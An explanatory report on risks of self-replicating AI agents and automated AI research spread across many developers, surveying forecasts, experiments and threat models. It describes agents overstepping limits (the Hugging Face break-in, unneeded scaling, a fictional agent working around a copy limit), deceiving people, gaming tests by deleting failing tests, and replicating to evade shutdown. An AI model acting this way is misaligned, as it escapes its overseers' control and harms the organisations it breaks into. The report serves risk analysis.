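# Risks of widely distributed automated AI development by many developers whose systems replicate

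## The scenario: many developers, automated research and systems that copy themselves

Widely distributed automated AI development is a possible future in which AI systems do most of the work of building better AI, thousands of separate people and organisations run such systems, and many of the systems copy themselves, with or without permission. Researchers in AI safety and policy disagree about how close this future is, how dangerous it would be, and whether it would be worse than one in which a few companies keep the most capable systems to themselves.

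Only parts of this scenario have happened. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. In experiments by the security group Palisade Research, AI systems broke into test computers and left working copies of a model running there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026).

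### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that these programs often learn automatically from data, without a programmer writing the rules. The program stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. A large model may have 500 billion weights, which at two bytes each take up about a terabyte and fit on a consumer external hard drive. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The least expensive way to alter it is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples.

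Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training a leading model can take three months or more on a huge number of chips, but running one copy afterwards takes far less compute.

Some companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and charge customers by use for requests sent over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that hosts its model can cut off a customer on short notice, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot retrieve the copies that people have downloaded.

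An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so it can carry out a task over many steps. It has three parts: the model, a program that passes the model's outputs to the tools and returns the results, and files of instructions and memory. An agent can copy some of these parts without the others, and much of what follows depends on which ones it copies.

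A developer is anyone who trains, modifies or builds on AI models, from a hobbyist to a large company. Frontier developers are the few companies that build the most capable models. An operator is whoever runs a given system and is responsible for it. A dental practice with a bookkeeping agent is only an operator, while OpenAI is all three. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developer or operator did not intend. A small, everyday example is an agent that deletes a failing software test in order to report that all tests pass.

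### Three conditions

The scenario combines automated development, many developers and replication. People often run these together, and they come apart easily.

Automated AI development means that AI systems choose, run or judge much of the work of building AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase more widely, for any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. By that definition, every frontier developer already does it, so what matters is the degree. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. These figures cover only one company, and Chan and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or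 days.

High automation does not by itself create a self-improvement loop, in which an AI system produces a better AI system that then takes over the same work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly requires that the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. An agent that makes a chatbot run 10% faster has improved a product, but unless the change also helps the agent do research, the process that produced the gain is no better than before. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. Agents already run complete research workflows, from idea to finished paper, but self-improvement begins only when someone applies that process to itself. In *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity treats using AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice, and is alarmed only by the case where AI controls the development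 of its successors with little or no practical human oversight.

The condition of many developers depends more on whether they can make decisions independently than on how many there are. If a thousand firms all send requests to one company's model, that company can cut off every one of them. Firms that hold their own model weights, or can switch suppliers within an hour, can each train, modify or release a system even if the others object.

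Replication, finally, means that systems produce further working systems.

Any of these three conditions can hold without the other two. A single frontier developer could use agents to automate its research in a sealed data centre, with no copies outside it. Ten thousand students could each fine-tune a downloaded model by hand for a course. A criminal could release a worm that copies a small language model from machine to machine without improving it.

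The problem also changes a good deal if any one of these conditions is missing. If systems do not replicate, each one stops when its owner stops paying for it. If AI does not do the development work, stray copies do not become more capable, while the defences around them improve. If there is only one developer, people know whom to contact about a problem.

### Four kinds of copying

Computers can copy files easily, so "self-replication" can describe anything from routine maintenance to an emergency. Asking what gets copied and who can stop it helps distinguish these cases.

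Authorised copying is the everyday case. An operator starts more copies of a system, or allows the system to start them, on machines that the operator controls. Web companies do this whenever traffic rises. The operator can shut the extra copies down, and so can the company that rents out the machines. Even so, a system may start more copies than it needs. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), agents ran a service on a cluster of machines and were told to keep its response time under 50 milliseconds as demand changed. Over ten trials, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B started 66 copies, exceeding what the job needed in every trial. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did the same job with 20 and never started more than it needed. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* presents this as a self-replication risk, but the agents were issuing a standard scaling command on a cluster to which the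 researchers had given them access, so the result is better evidence of careless scaling than of escape.

In instruction copying, an agent reproduces only its instructions and memory, and the new copy sends its requests to a company's model just as the old one did. This requires transferring very little data. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running agents, the text files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. A slow home connection of 10 megabits per second can upload them in a fraction of a second, while a terabyte of model weights would take more than nine days. The company that hosts the model can cancel the account, which stops every copy that relies on it. But the company must first distinguish the copies' requests from those of its ordinary customers, and an agent with some money can open another account or move to a competitor.

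Weight copying removes that dependence, because the agent puts the model itself on a new machine and starts it there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, open-weight models in the Palisade experiments copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not reach theirs, which are on company servers, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into exfiltration, in which a model takes its own weights out to an external server, and adaptation, in which it copes with the new environment. An open-weight model's weights are already publicly available, so of these two steps only adaptation remains an obstacle.

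According to the UK AI Security Institute, replication in the wild would also require the ability to obtain money or compute, and a machine needs enough memory to hold the model. But no single party can stop weight copying once it has started. The owner of a machine can wipe it, a hosting company can clear its own servers, an internet provider can restrict infected customers, and police can seize equipment inside their own borders. When Anthropic published its own tests on October 12, 2026, it similarly warned that such systems would have no central switch-off point, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

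In successor training, a system trains a modified model and runs it alongside itself or in its own place. This can take anything from a few hours of fine-tuning on one machine to a full training run that only a rich company can afford. Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms at Georgia Tech, explained how this differs from plain copying in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*. Some worms change their signature and behaviour as they spread. An AI system that spread through hijacked devices would have to retrain its own models to do the same, which Anthropic did not attempt in its tests.

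People have two good chances to stop a successor before it runs. Whoever supplies the compute can refuse or halt the training, and the operator can insist on testing the new model first. Decentralised training, which spreads the work of training one model over machines in many places, often with many owners, would make it harder for suppliers to step in, since none of them would see the whole job. Once the successor is running on machines outside the operator's control, removing it is as hard as removing copied weights, and searching for the original model's file will not find it.

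Autonomous replication means that an AI system sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Copying its instructions, copying its weights and training a successor can all count, but authorised copying does not. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) describe autonomous replication as a widely recognised "red line" for frontier AI, which makes sense only if routine scaling is excluded.

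### A hypothetical case, step by step

The following case is invented. It involves no villain and no especially brilliant machine.

1. A firm of nine people sells software that reads customs forms. It downloads an open-weight model, builds an agent around it, rents a few machines from a cloud company and sets the agent to raise the software's accuracy by running experiments overnight. The firm can cap the spending, keep the agent off the open internet and switch it off at will.

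2. Experiments pile up, so the firm allows the agent to start copies and run several at once. This is authorised copying. Somebody needs to set a limit and look at the count now and then, for the reason that Zhang and colleagues found.

3. One copy fine-tunes the model, and the new version scores higher on the firm's tests. The firm automates the handover: whichever version scores best takes over the research. It now has a small self-improvement loop, which may well run out of gains after a few rounds. This is probably the best place in the whole story for a person to step in, because a single reviewer could still hold back each new version. The tests measure how well a system reads customs forms. They do not measure whether it still shuts down on command.

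4. Pleased with the result, the firm publishes everything: code, instructions and weights. Four hundred other developers adopt the design. Until that day, closing one cloud account would have ended the matter. The website that hosts the files can still take them down, but it cannot reach the copies that people have already downloaded.

5. Adopters make changes. One removes the limit on copies because it slows the work. The same adopter tells the agent to keep the service running, and gives it a payment account so that an unpaid bill will not interrupt it. A bank or cloud company could insist at this point on a named person who answers for the account.

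6. That adopter's business fails and its staff move on. The copies go on taking small paid jobs and paying for their machines. Nobody has broken into anything, and from the cloud company's side this is a customer who pays on time. The company could ask its customers to confirm every few months that a human is still in charge, if a law or its own interest gave it a reason to.

7. Some time later the cloud company closes the account over an unrelated dispute. A copy with spare funds, still under the instruction to keep the service running, rents machines from a second company abroad and moves its weights there. This is autonomous replication. It goes on training successors when it can afford to, and within a year its descendants differ from the published design. Stopping them now takes cooperation between several hosting companies, in several countries, that have never heard of the customs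 firm.

Firms already take the early steps or easily could. Steps six and seven are conjecture. They require an unattended agent to earn more than it spends, month after month, and to recover from every expired password and software update. Most abandoned copies would presumably fail at some task like these, but the scenario requires only a few to succeed.

A malicious person could skip most of these steps and go almost straight to the end. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats the deliberate release of self-replicating agents and replication on an agent's own initiative as separate threats, the second of which faces additional barriers. The customs firm's story falls somewhere between the two, because people make every important decision up to step six but none of them chooses the outcome.

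### How it differs from an intelligence explosion and from a single escape

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Writers usually set it inside one company. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a version from Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, in which perhaps fewer than a hundred top human researchers drive the biggest advances today, and a company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems need about as much compute to run as current ones, a single frontier developer could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Whether progress would then speed up or fade depends on whether the returns to research effort, written as r, are above or below 1, where r compares the growth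 of research labour with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

All of that copying is authorised and takes place on machines that one company owns or rents. The company could stop it, and a government that wanted to stop it would know which company to approach. The customs firm and its imitators have a tiny fraction of that compute, and their systems may improve slowly or hardly at all. Their scenario is a problem even if r is not above 1, because nobody can stop it. The two scenarios can also reinforce each other, since a method that an intelligence explosion produced inside one company could leak to thousands of small developers.

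The story of a single escaped system also differs in that it has one origin. The nearest real event is the Hugging Face incident of 2026, which Chan and colleagues describe. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to complete hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was serious but traceable, because one company ran all the agents. In the distributed scenario, the copies come from unrelated developers, run on different weights and do different jobs, and most of them have lawful owners. The scenario doesn't begin with an escape, and removing one family of copies leaves the others running.

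### Where the idea came from

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build another like itself. It needs a part that builds whatever a written description specifies, a part that copies descriptions, and a controller that runs the two in turn and puts the copy inside the new machine. The machine follows the description as instructions but also copies it without interpreting it, so an accidental change in the description passes to every later generation. In software, the code and weights serve as the description. Weight copying duplicates them, and successor training deliberately rewrites them.

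The idea that machines could design better machines comes from I. J. Good, an early computer scientist. Toner and colleagues recount that Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than humans would do this, causing an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development. On this reading, the process can involve AI agents, humans, automated tests and computing infrastructure, not just one program rewriting its own code, so it need not be confined to one laboratory.

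*Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, June 6, 2023) is an early version of the scenario with many developers, written as fiction in a training programme called AI Safety Camp. In the story, open-source developers build thousands of specialised agents that trade services with one another. One small group adds an agent that can rewrite its own core loop, the sequence of requests it sends to language models, to raise its average score on a set of tests. The group includes a routine to prevent the agent from running more than one copy of itself. The agent treats the resulting error message as a bug and works around it, and the copies spread to outside servers, each slightly different. At first they rely on other people's models. When the companies begin to switch those models off, some agents copy whole mid-sized models to new servers, moving from instruction copying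 to weight copying. Detection programs remove the copies that are easy to find, while those that are harder to find continue to multiply.

The authors offered this story as an example, not a prediction, and said they were guessing about how far such self-improvement could go. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under the story that the best systems would probably always be in the big laboratories, and that the open-source models of the time were not smart enough to start such an ecosystem, though he did not think it completely implausible. His first doubt bears on an assumption the authors had listed, that no leading company builds a much more general system first. The story depends on this because a system that powerful would probably find a way to stop the replicating agents from ever getting loose.

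## The case that the danger is near

Kokotajlo doubted in 2023 that open-source models were smart enough to start an ecosystem of replicating agents. People who think the danger is near believe that this is ceasing to be true. Put as strongly as possible, their case has five premises:

1. AI systems are quickly taking over the work of building AI.
2. What the leading companies' systems can do, many other developers' systems can do within months.
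3. AI systems are getting better at setting up working copies of themselves.
4. Among many developers, some will allow this or fail to prevent it.
5. Nobody can recall copies that run outside anyone's control.

If all five premises hold over the next two or three years, self-improving systems will be running in many places and nobody will be able to stop them. Most people who hold this view defend only one or two of them. Some write about self-improvement and others about replication, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

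### Premise 1: automation is moving fast

In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "there's a likely chance (60%+) that no-human-involved AI R&D" happens by the end of 2028, by which he meant a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". In the same essay he gave about 60% for a slightly stricter event, in which a frontier model "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself", and 30% for that event by the end of 2027. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he called it "more likely than not" that by the end of 2028 someone could tell a system to make a better version of itself and it would do so alone. All three forecasts are about self-improvement, not replication. They are also about what a model will be able to do, so they could prove correct even if a company with such a model kept people in charge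 of every training run.

Clark cites tests on which AI scores have risen steeply. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. By his account, it rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. On one of Anthropic's own tests, in which a model tries to speed up the training code for a small language model, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. AI systems did less well at fine-tuning small open-weight models, where the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions tuned by the companies' own staff.

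A computer can score all of these tasks, so they are better evidence about engineering than about choosing what to research. The economics newsletter Noahpinion also describes the evidence on research taste, the ability to pick worthwhile experiments, as less clear. Clark agrees but thinks this matters less than people suppose. He argues that most progress in AI comes from enlarging a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so even uncreative systems could improve themselves, though more slowly. His figure for 2027 is lower because he still has doubts about AI creativity.

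Chan and colleagues arrived at a similar date in September 2026. They wrote that "months-long AI R&D projects will be automated by mid-2028" if recent trends continue, and called the extrapolation tentative. It uses the same METR measure, whose doubling time fell from about seven months to about three after 2024. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach nearly four working years by June 2028 if it doubled every three months, around nine working months if it doubled every four, and about five working weeks if it doubled every seven. The forecast would still hold if growth slowed somewhat, but not if the older rate returned. Noahpinion still gives seven months as the doubling time for software engineering.

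The two forecasts should count as roughly one piece of evidence, since Clark is a co-author of the second and both rely on METR's measurements. Clark has said that if nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2028, there is "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm" that people will have to fix. Earlier signs that the forecasts are failing would be more useful, such as a longer doubling time, or benchmark scores that keep rising while the companies' research does not get faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes full self-improvement as possible sooner than most institutions are ready for, but "not inevitable".

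Clark worries about faults accumulating across generations rather than about speed itself. If a method for keeping systems aligned succeeds 99.9% of the time in each generation, the chance that it has never failed is about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This calculation assumes that nobody finds and repairs a fault along the way, which fits an abandoned system much better than a model inside a frontier company.

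### Premise 2: the ability spreads within months

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months. For example, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download on June 13, 2026. According to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, the model performed at finding software flaws in roughly the same range as one of Anthropic's most restricted models.

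Premise 2 has to hold for running a research programme, though, not just for finding flaws. It would fail if open-weight models kept up on short tests but fell behind on projects that take weeks. It could also fail because of secrecy, since Chan and colleagues point out that companies use the relevant systems internally before releasing them. If a company automates its research with a model that it does not release for a year, a four-month lag behind released models becomes a sixteen-month lag behind the event that Clark is forecasting.

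### Premise 3: systems can increasingly copy themselves

Palisade Research makes the boldest claim about the present. Euronews (2026) quotes its researchers as saying that "autonomous AI self-replication is no longer hypothetical". In their tests, the models broke into computers in which the researchers had planted security flaws, so the result does not show that a model could do the same against ordinary defences.

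Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for dangerous abilities in AI models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), the team wrote that small models "may be months away from being capable enough to self-replicate" on cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could already complete the self-replication process in a simplified test. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match that level by the end of 2026, and small replicators "may be possible soon after".

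The news coverage was less careful. The Straits Times reported that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, but Zhou and Freeman had forecast only a level of performance by that date on a test from which they had removed some of the security. Their forecast is still the first of these to come due, so it will be an early check on the method of extending past trends.

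Model size is the obstacle for now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that the models that can finish the sequence are too large for the devices, while those that fit cannot reliably finish it. If that gap stopped narrowing, Premise 3 would fail in this form. Other forms would remain, because a replicator does not have to run on household devices. The Red Team also considers models that break into data centres and models that "scam people for compute credits", a phrase quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*.

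### Premises 4 and 5: somebody slips, and the copies stay

Premise 4 assumes very little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that in a world with a "sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, the risk depends on how carefully each one trains its models, how well it can inspect them and whether it will hold them back. He offers this as a reason for optimism about good practice and good law, but it also means that a careful developer cannot make up for a careless one. OpenAI has far more money and staff than nearly any other developer, yet it failed to contain its agents in the Hugging Face incident. Chan and colleagues point to further incident reports from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, both about cybersecurity testing. With thousands of developers, at least one failure is close to certain unless something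 other than each developer's own care prevents it. A safeguard that survived fine-tuning, or a check by compute suppliers, would weaken the premise.

Premise 5 depends on the Red Team's warning that there is no place from which to switch such systems off. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, goes further, warning that the world is fast nearing a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI" (quoted in Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*).

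The Red Team expects the number of copies of such a replicator to double over days, which is slow only by the standards of computer worms. At one doubling every four days, a single copy would become about a million in eighty days if nobody interfered. People would interfere, though, and the population shrinks whenever they remove copies faster than the remaining ones replicate. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that defenders have an advantage because a fast-spreading worm has to send files of several gigabytes to each new machine. Network operators can notice that traffic, and the worm would have to spread more slowly to hide it.

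Premise 5 can still be true despite all of that, because containing a population is much easier than eliminating it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that criminals have run botnets, networks of hijacked devices, since the early days of the internet, and that botnets are still around. But the internet has kept working despite them. If replicating AI systems were merely as hard to get rid of as existing malware, premise 5 would be true and the outcome would be an expensive nuisance. Whether the outcome is worse than that depends on premises 1 and 2, which concern what the copies can do and whether they get better at it.

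### From a few companies to many developers

Even if frontier developers automate AI research in 2028, thousands of others may not do so soon afterwards. Automated research requires compute as well as a capable model, so its rapid spread depends on a stronger version of premise 2 than the four-month lag supports.

According to the figures Chan and colleagues use, OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text about the length of a short word) a day. A model working on AI research produces about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a human researcher a day. OpenAI's capacity is therefore equivalent to the daily output of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be about ten times higher or lower.

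A developer with a millionth of that capacity would still have the equivalent of twenty researchers. This is probably the best argument that automation would spread quickly once the models did, because twenty tireless researchers would transform a small firm. But the calculation covers only the cost of running the models. Researchers also need compute for experiments and for training the successor, and a firm with a millionth of OpenAI's capacity has very little for either. So premise 2 might well imply that many developers would have automated research, while leaving open whether their systems would improve much.

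Rogue copies on household devices would be far more limited. In the Red Team's tests, fifteen television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, they would need about fifteen days to match one researcher's daily output. Cybernews mentions a recent botnet, Kimwolf, of more than 1.8 million Android devices. If every device performed like those boxes, the whole network would generate as much text as about 8,000 researchers, or about 1/2,500 of OpenAI's output. It would also be using a model that could not complete the Red Team's replication test.

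Clark's 60% also applies only to premise 1, not to the conclusion. If, for illustration, each of the other four premises has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 25%. At 95% each, it is about 49%. The higher figure could be right, since the same growth in AI ability would help make several of the premises true. But someone who accepts Clark's forecast can still consistently think that the distributed scenario is unlikely by 2028.

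### Writers who join self-improvement to replication

Amodei comes closest among the heads of frontier companies. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower development because AI is getting better at building AI and because the Hugging Face incident showed agents acting together against targets unrelated to their task. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* summarises both reasons. Amodei connected them through speed, fearing that capabilities are growing so fast that such a swarm might seize the whole internet within six to twelve months. That puts the danger between March and September 2027, well before Clark's date. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes his warning in full. The Korea Times described the Red Team's post a month later as apparently the first attempt to explain how this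 might happen, but the post describes a slow spread across television boxes, a much weaker claim than the seizure of the whole internet. Chan and colleagues join the two subjects in a single sentence, which warns that more capable systems might persist in networks outside their operators' infrastructure.

Anthropic, which employs Clark, Amodei and the Red Team, sells access to closed models, so warnings about open-weight models suit its business. Its measurements are worth checking for that reason, but there is little reason to dismiss them, since Palisade separately reached a similar conclusion about replication.

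Some writers on AI safety forums, unusually, worry more about replicating swarms than about automated researchers in laboratories. Their argument does not depend on premise 1. They argue that a swarm of agents can vary its instructions, tools and shared notes while the weights stay the same, and that the variants best at breaking into machines or avoiding removal will leave the most copies. They compare this to human culture, which advanced enormously while the brain hardly changed. On this view, the many small developers matter mostly as places where a swarm could start, and none of them needs a research programme. How far such a swarm could get depends on how much an agent can improve with its weights fixed. The writers admit they do not know, and one has proposed finding out by evolving agents' instructions and tools in a simulated environment.

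## The case that the danger is distant or limited

People who doubt the scenario usually think either that it will not happen soon or that it would do little harm. Someone could consistently hold only the second view, expecting replicating agents all over the internet by 2028 but expecting them to be about as dangerous as spam. Forecasts and tests of AI systems help estimate when the scenario might happen, while the harm depends more on how much compute these agents could get and how well defenders would cope.

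### Many conditions at once

Suppose a stray system becomes a serious danger only if it escapes its operator, earns enough to pay for its machines, sets up working copies, survives attempts to remove it and becomes more capable. If each of these five stages has a 50% chance given the ones before it, a single attempt has about a 3% chance of success (0.5⁵ = 1/32).

That is a good reason not to worry about any particular abandoned agent, but many developers would make many attempts. If n attempts are independent and each has a 1/32 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (31/32)ⁿ, which is 27% for ten attempts, 50% for 22 and 96% for a hundred.

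Sceptics can fairly object that replication attempts would not be independent. Some conditions vary between attempts, such as whether the operator capped the agent's spending. Others are the same for every attempt, such as whether any current agent can earn more than its compute costs while banks and cloud companies are looking for it. If no current agent can, all the attempts would fail for that reason, however many there were.

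The stages can also depend on one another within a single attempt, which supports the opposing view. A model that is good enough to make money online is probably good enough to repair its own servers too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current models are competent and pass each stage 90% of the time, and a 50% chance that they are not and pass each stage only 10% of the time. The overall chance of passing any one stage is still 50%, but the chance that an attempt passes every stage is now about 30%.

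| Assumption | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five stages vary independently between attempts | 3% | 27% | 96% |
| One stage is a shared fact about the world, four vary | 3% | 24% | 50% |
| All five stages are shared facts | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Success at every stage depends on whether models are competent | 30% | 50% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions gives a small result only if the conditions are mostly shared across attempts and mostly independent of one another. Even shared conditions can change. If a model cannot support itself this year, its successor may be able to next year, so the argument casts much more doubt on the danger in 2027 than on the danger over the whole of the 2030s. The table also leaves out changes in defenses. If a clumsy replicator made the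 news, cloud companies might start checking their customers, which would make every later attempt harder.

### Operators who want to stay in control

The number of attempts also depends on how many operators let a system escape their control. Operators have reason to prevent this, since they pay for every copy and lose customers if the copies misbehave. The companies with the best models have further reasons to keep them internal. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers, who were asked whether companies would release models capable of speeding up AI research. Protecting a lead over competitors came up in twelve interviews as a reason to keep such models internal, and scarce compute came up in ten. One former frontier researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do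 work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, in which case selling access to outsiders makes little sense. If companies did keep these models internal, small developers would get the same abilities late.

The same interviews contain the reply. In ten of them, researchers expected the need for investment and revenue to push companies towards release.

A company may also want to control its AI systems and be unable to. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). So commercial incentives probably prevent a lot of carelessness by solvent firms that understand what they are running, but they do nothing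 about criminals, or about the customs firm's imitator after it goes bankrupt.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves. Doubts about speed were more common, and sixteen interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Researchers raised compute as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five, although some who mentioned compute thought that engineering and more hardware would deal with it.

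Fifteen researchers distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which. The student added that machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Two others also said the hard part is recognising good ideas, since AI systems can already produce any number of ideas. One researcher at a frontier company objected to the idea of a sudden event and expected gradual change that people would see coming.

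Academics were more sceptical than company staff, but the unflattering explanations each group gave for the other's view don't settle who is right. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out false. Some academics said that colleagues who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

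The counts also should not be read as a poll, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues found some of them through their publications on self-improvement. The interviews are old for such a fast-moving subject. GPT-5 was new at the time and could complete tasks of about two hours by METR's measure, while the best model in February 2026 could complete 12-hour tasks. The questions concerned automated research at companies, so doubts about an explosion there have little bearing on replication by small developers.

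The most distant dates for artificial general intelligence come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The median expert's date is 2050 and the median superforecaster's is 2047. The definition is demanding, requiring a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel predicted when most of its own members would agree that such a system exists.

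Those dates also assume that the milestone is reached before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. Taking the expert medians at face value, the chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. The experts put 75% on the milestone by 2065 if it happens before 2100, so the overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

These forecasts are only weak evidence against the scenario. A system could automate AI research, or copy itself across rented servers, even if it were bad at legal work and expensive to use for accounting. It could also do so even if the company that built it used it only internally and never sold it.

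On a question closer to this subject, the same survey's panel underestimated the pace of progress. The survey asked in April and May 2026 how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability on METR's software tests by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which meant that most of the growth the panel expected by December had already happened.

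### How METR's view has changed

METR's work on replication began as a way of measuring AI systems. In July 2023 it proposed testing for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the capacity to acquire resources, make copies and cope with new obstacles. As Pan and colleagues note, a model could qualify without stealing its own weights. Some sceptics think the test was only a useful proxy for the dangers that matter, which are harder to test for, and that people later mistook it for a prediction of catastrophe.

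METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes how the danger could arise. A model leaves its developer's control through theft, a leak, open release or escape. Agents running on it make money, legally or illegally, and spend it on compute for more copies. They must then grow into a population large enough to cause serious damage while withstanding attempts to shut them down.

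METR's researchers disagreed about whether a population of self-replicating AI systems would reach the scale of 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chips then standard for advanced AI. Renting that many would cost about $175 million a year, assuming $2 per chip per hour. The chips could hold roughly 600 copies of a model whose weights take up a terabyte, and each copy could run many agents at once. An operation of that size would be large for a criminal enterprise but small for an AI company. METR gave the threat lower priority than others because it thought some of the required abilities, such as making millions of dollars and evading a coordinated shutdown, were more advanced than those needed for other routes to disaster.

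A year later, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged that, if progress stayed on trend, OpenAI's agents were very unlikely to manage rogue replication in the following six months. One reason was that METR expected agents to still fail more than 20% of the time on some day-long tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each such task would complete twenty in a row about 1% of the time, although a real agent could often recover from a failure. METR also found that agents do worse in messy real settings than on tests. Some that solved hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine, and an agent hiding from fraud investigators would face a much harder setting.

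This judgement was meant to apply only for a limited time. In METR's worst case, OpenAI's models would reach a time horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and the best model from any company had nearly reached that by February. METR had said that even 20 hours would be too little for rogue replication, so its conclusion still held, but by a much smaller margin than "worst case" suggests.

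METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

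Some of the detailed findings still support the sceptics. Agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents, all of which a system would need to survive outside human control. They routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, but METR knew of no cases outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. A rogue deployment on a company's own servers also falls far short of a population of systems that pays for its own computing elsewhere.

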